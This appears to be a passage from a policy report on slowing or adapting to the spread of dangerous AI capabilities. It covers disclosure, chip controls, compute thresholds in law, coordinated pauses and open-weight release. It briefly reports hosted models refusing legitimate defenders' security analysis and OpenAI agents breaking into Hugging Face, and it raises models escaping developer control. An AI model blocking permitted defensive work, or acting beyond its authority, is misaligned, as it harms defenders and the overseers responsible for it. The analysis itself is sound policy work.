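Disclosing that a capability exists is therefore much safer than disclosing how to get it. A criminal who read in April that Claude Mythos Preview could attack browsers was no closer to having such an attack. Rival developers learned that the capability was possible, which can save them a lot of searching. OpenAI can't have needed the hint, because it was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic made its announcement. Z.ai might have needed it, since it released GLM-5.3 four months later and advertised the model by comparing it with Anthropic's, though by then hacking was an obvious thing to work on.

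Disclosing particular software flaws is riskier now than in 2020, when Shevlane and Dafoe viewed it favourably on the assumption that patches arrive quickly. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In October, attacks on PHP surged within an hour of OpenAI's announcement that it had found critical flaws in the language. Developers can avoid some of this risk by announcing the capability publicly and reporting the flaws privately, as Anthropic mostly did in April.

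A warning about a model can look like marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very good. Critics accused OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 of exaggerating. The best remedy is to let outsiders test the model. Few outsiders could check the full GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026, outside tests supported Anthropic's claims about building attacks more than its claims about finding flaws. A developer could also avoid this accusation by telling only governments and a few companies, but then nobody else could check the claim, and defenders who weren't told would have less time to prepare.

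### Holding the capability back

The most ambitious plan for restriction is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep AI that could help make weapons away from terrorists and small rogue states, much as governments do with enriched uranium. They consider these groups less predictable than the great powers, which can deter each other with threats, so they want to limit what the groups can do.

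The plan begins with chips because they are physical objects that officials can count. Anyone selling high-end AI chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. Software built into a chip could use signal delays to estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut the chip down if it was in the wrong country. AI companies would also guard their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out the strongest foreign intelligence services is implausible and that trying would do more harm than good, partly because so many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Developers would check customers' identities before allowing sensitive work, and the law would presume developers partly responsible if someone used their models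 to cause serious harm.

For open-weight models, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing any model as capable as an expert virologist.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains why falling costs undermine a plan like this. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters, but to control a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year as the capability gets cheaper. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective as inspectors went from checking enrichment plants to investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of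 uranium.

AI capabilities have already spread to some extent. Four years after GPT-3 came out, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more compute than GPT-3, according to a count cited in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

The lag formula from earlier, ln *R* / ln *G*, gives a rough estimate of how long chip controls can delay a follower. If efficiency gains let a dollar buy four times as much each year, a control that cut a follower's compute to a tenth would delay every capability by ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years, but would not prevent any of them. The real delay would probably be shorter, since followers can distil the leaders' models.

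Hendrycks and colleagues argue that compute is the best thing to control because its correlation with model performance is over 95%. That is a good reason to expect the developers with the most chips to lead, but it doesn't show that a given capability will keep needing the same number of chips. Z.ai, for example, got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 without training a new base model.

The proposed ban on AI models with expert-level virology skills may also have come too late. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored most virology experts on questions in their own specialties, and open-weight models have probably passed o3's general level since. A ban would now need a stricter definition of "expert-level", perhaps based on how much a model helps someone in a real laboratory, which is slow and expensive to measure.

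Supporters of restriction can reply that a delay is worth having even if prevention is impossible, and Toner agrees. She wants developers to keep pushing back the date when dangerous capabilities become widely available, and she suspects that many people who call for non-proliferation would privately settle for a delay of a year or two. The difference between delay and prevention still matters in practice, because a government that expects its controls to hold forever has little reason to prepare for their failure.

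Restrictions can also go wrong immediately. Within hours of the June export order, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including the Americans who were using them to repair software, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

### Laws that depend on training compute

Several laws regulate AI models according to the number of operations used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above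 $500 million.

Compute is a convenient trigger for disclosure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, long before anyone can test the model. Bernardi and colleagues point out that reports of large training runs can show in advance where new capabilities are likely to appear. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

But a fixed threshold goes out of date. As algorithms improve, a dangerous capability needs fewer operations, so models below the threshold can eventually have it. Better chips also make operations cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable.

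If a capability first appears in a model that took *F* operations to train, and better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor *a* each year, the requirement falls to a threshold of *T* operations after ln(*F*/*T*) / ln *a* years. Models below the threshold can then have the capability. For a capability that first needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the requirement reaches the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in 2.1 years with threefold progress a year, and in one year with tenfold progress. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for AlphaFold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $21 million. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, that cost falls below $3 million within five years.

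Some important models are already below both thresholds.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Above the EU threshold | Above California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 10<sup>20</sup> | No | No |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No | No |
| Evo 2 (genome design) | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| OpenAI's o1 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | Yes | No |

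If the estimates are right, a European regulator relying on compute alone would have examined o1 and ignored R1, even though R1 was nearly as good on some benchmarks and anybody could download it.

Legislators can partly fix this in several ways, all awkward. Lowering the threshold every year keeps old capabilities covered but brings in more and more small developers. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which helps only if someone notices the danger. A 2023 US executive order set a separate, much lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have crossed it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

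A threshold that rises with the largest training runs would stay manageable because it would always cover just a few developers. Bernardi and colleagues think such relative rules may remain feasible for longer than rules about an absolute level of ability, but would need adaptation measures alongside them. Such a threshold would help find new dangers early, which is also why Pilz and colleagues recommend overseeing the biggest developers. But it would do nothing about the same dangers two years later, when a company too small for the law to cover can reproduce them.

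### Pausing

A leading developer can hold back a finished model or stop training the next one. Holding back a finished model slows distillation. Stopping training delays the next dangerous capability but gives the public no extra time before the current one spreads, because followers working on their own reach it at the same speed whether or not the leader keeps training.

It is also unclear how long a company can wait without doing too much harm to its business. That depends on its lead over the nearest rival, which may be much shorter than its lead over open-weight models. OpenAI released a rival to Anthropic's Mythos Preview within 16 days, while the first comparable open-weight model took 143. If Anthropic had stopped all its work until defenders were ready, it would have been losing customers to OpenAI for most of that time. OpenAI's pauses in August lasted weeks, and it still released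 Astra on 3 September. That suggests a leader can pause for a few weeks to secure its systems, but not for the months or years that many defences take.

If the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. The usual answer is a coordinated pause, in which developers agree beforehand that if any of them finds a specified dangerous capability, all of them will stop the relevant work until they have safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary pauses in a sentence, arguing that governments want AI for military dominance and will race regardless. They may be too quick, because a government gives up much less by accepting a short pause with a clear purpose than by abandoning the race.

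The harder problem is that collective restraint becomes less likely to hold as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that all keep it is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 86%. With the 29 organisations that had passed GPT-3's training compute by 2024, it is 23%. Real developers are not independent, because one company's restraint can encourage another's, as it did with GPT-2. But two students who disagreed with withholding that model were enough to end OpenAI's control of it. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

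A coordinated pause is therefore most likely to work at the start of a lead, when only a few developers could break it, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

Governments can realistically hope that a pause will slow the arrival of new dangerous capabilities, but not the spread of existing ones. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and Toner thinks that controls built into chips might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement about such systems, though the technology needs much more work. An agreement not to reproduce last year's capabilities would be nearly impossible to verify, because the work could be done on a cluster small enough to go unnoticed.

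The case for pausing is stronger if the danger comes from the model itself. Most arguments about leads assume that the harm begins when the wrong people get the capability. But if a model might escape its developer's control, the harm could begin with the first copy, and being months ahead would give no warning. Toner says her argument for adapting to AI misuse does not cover this risk.

### Publishing the weights

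A strong argument for open release is that restrictions also stop defenders. In July, Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried models hosted by other companies. They had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an intruder. The company then finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

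The problem affects more than one company. SaferAI could not finish measuring Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability because the model refused so often, according to The Next Web. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, argues that safeguards which block legitimate defenders put those defenders at a disadvantage as long as attackers can use capable models without such safeguards.

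The episode is a better argument for having some capable open-weight model available than for publishing every stronger one. Hugging Face needed help reading attack records, which didn't take a model that could write the best exploits, and GLM-5.2 was good enough. Hugging Face's business also includes hosting open models, so it has an interest in promoting them. Vetted access would have solved part of the problem, and CNA reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme afterwards. But a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved, and using a hosted model still means sending sensitive data to someone else.

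Supporters of open release also argue that a new model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open-weight models. They say that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model burdens defenders without stopping attackers. This comparison is useful, and Anthropic used the same reasoning against the June order when it showed that a freely downloadable model could find the flaws that had alarmed the government.

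This reasoning becomes dangerous when every developer uses it in turn. Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should ignore the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing and ask what the whole field should decide. Otherwise, each group can excuse itself by pointing to the next. Comparing each new model with earlier open-weight models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, also lets small increases in danger add up. If each new model is 25% more dangerous than the one before, the danger grows more than ninefold over ten releases. A developer could avoid this by comparing its model with a fixed baseline or with the defences already in place.

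The most serious objection to open release is that nobody can undo it, even if a new training method later makes the model far more dangerous. A developer that waits can still publish in three months, which favours waiting when the evidence is unclear. But waiting also harms defenders, mostly those whom no company has vetted.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. There is too little evidence so far to tell who is right. Nobody has publicly traced a break-in to GLM-5.3, but Hugging Face's investigation is only one case.

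### Preparing for the capability to spread

Toner's alternative to permanent control is to treat the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer begins when someone can clearly forecast a capability, so it can start earlier than the lead times measured so far, which begin when a developer first finds the capability in a finished model. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. The two ways to lengthen it are to forecast better and to delay the spread.

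For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids and other vital services change their security practices, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing treatments that work against many diseases. She offers these only as examples, since she is not an expert in either field.

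Bernardi and colleagues provide a more systematic way to find such measures. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions apply to the first two steps. Adaptation means accepting that the capability has spread and intervening later. Here is how they apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure:

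- **Avoid** the dangerous use, for example through international agreements to track and prosecute attackers.
- **Defend** against the initial harm by finding and patching flaws with AI and sharing information about attacks.
- **Remedy** the wider effects with backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the electricity grid and compensation for victims.

Most of the work in 2026 was defence. Project Glasswing was a race to patch software, and recovery from successful attacks got much less money and attention. Recovery deserves more of both, because it helps whichever flaw an attacker uses, even one that nobody knew about beforehand.

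They are also the best answer to the objection that some dangers favour attackers whatever defenders do. A country may be unable to prevent every engineered outbreak, but protective equipment and early detection would still reduce deaths. This answer is incomplete, because a bad enough attack would cause intolerable harm even if the response were good. That is why Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop the most dangerous biological models from spreading.

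The other major objection is that a lead of a few months is too short to build a defence. If a defence takes *P* months to build and the lead lasts *L* months, the work has to begin *P* − *L* months before the developer finds the capability. The American rules on DNA orders will take full effect 29 months after the president's order. With a lead of five months, officials would have needed to start two years before the discovery. Patching a single flaw takes weeks, which is shorter than the lead, but patching thousands of them with volunteer labour takes longer.

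Toner accepts that the buffer may prove too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. Z.ai's step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026 came close to this.

The organisations that gained most from the head start had started preparing before it began. Mozilla, for example, already had a system for finding and tracking flaws when Mythos Preview arrived. A bank or hospital can also prepare without waiting for a warning about a particular model, by learning what software it runs, installing updates faster and practising recovery from backups.

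The political case for this work has recently become stronger. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they see making models safer and limiting their spread as only part of the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan had already made resilience their main response to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil), where they warned that drastic measures to control a superintelligence could make things worse if AI develops like earlier technologies. Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake.

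They argue that the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. If so, attackers may take a while to adopt new models, which would help explain why the autumn of 2026 was not worse. But defenders are slow too, and they usually have more rules, older equipment and more people to persuade. As Papadatos puts it, a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Resilience is still worth paying for, but a hospital needs to start building it long before the next model is announced.
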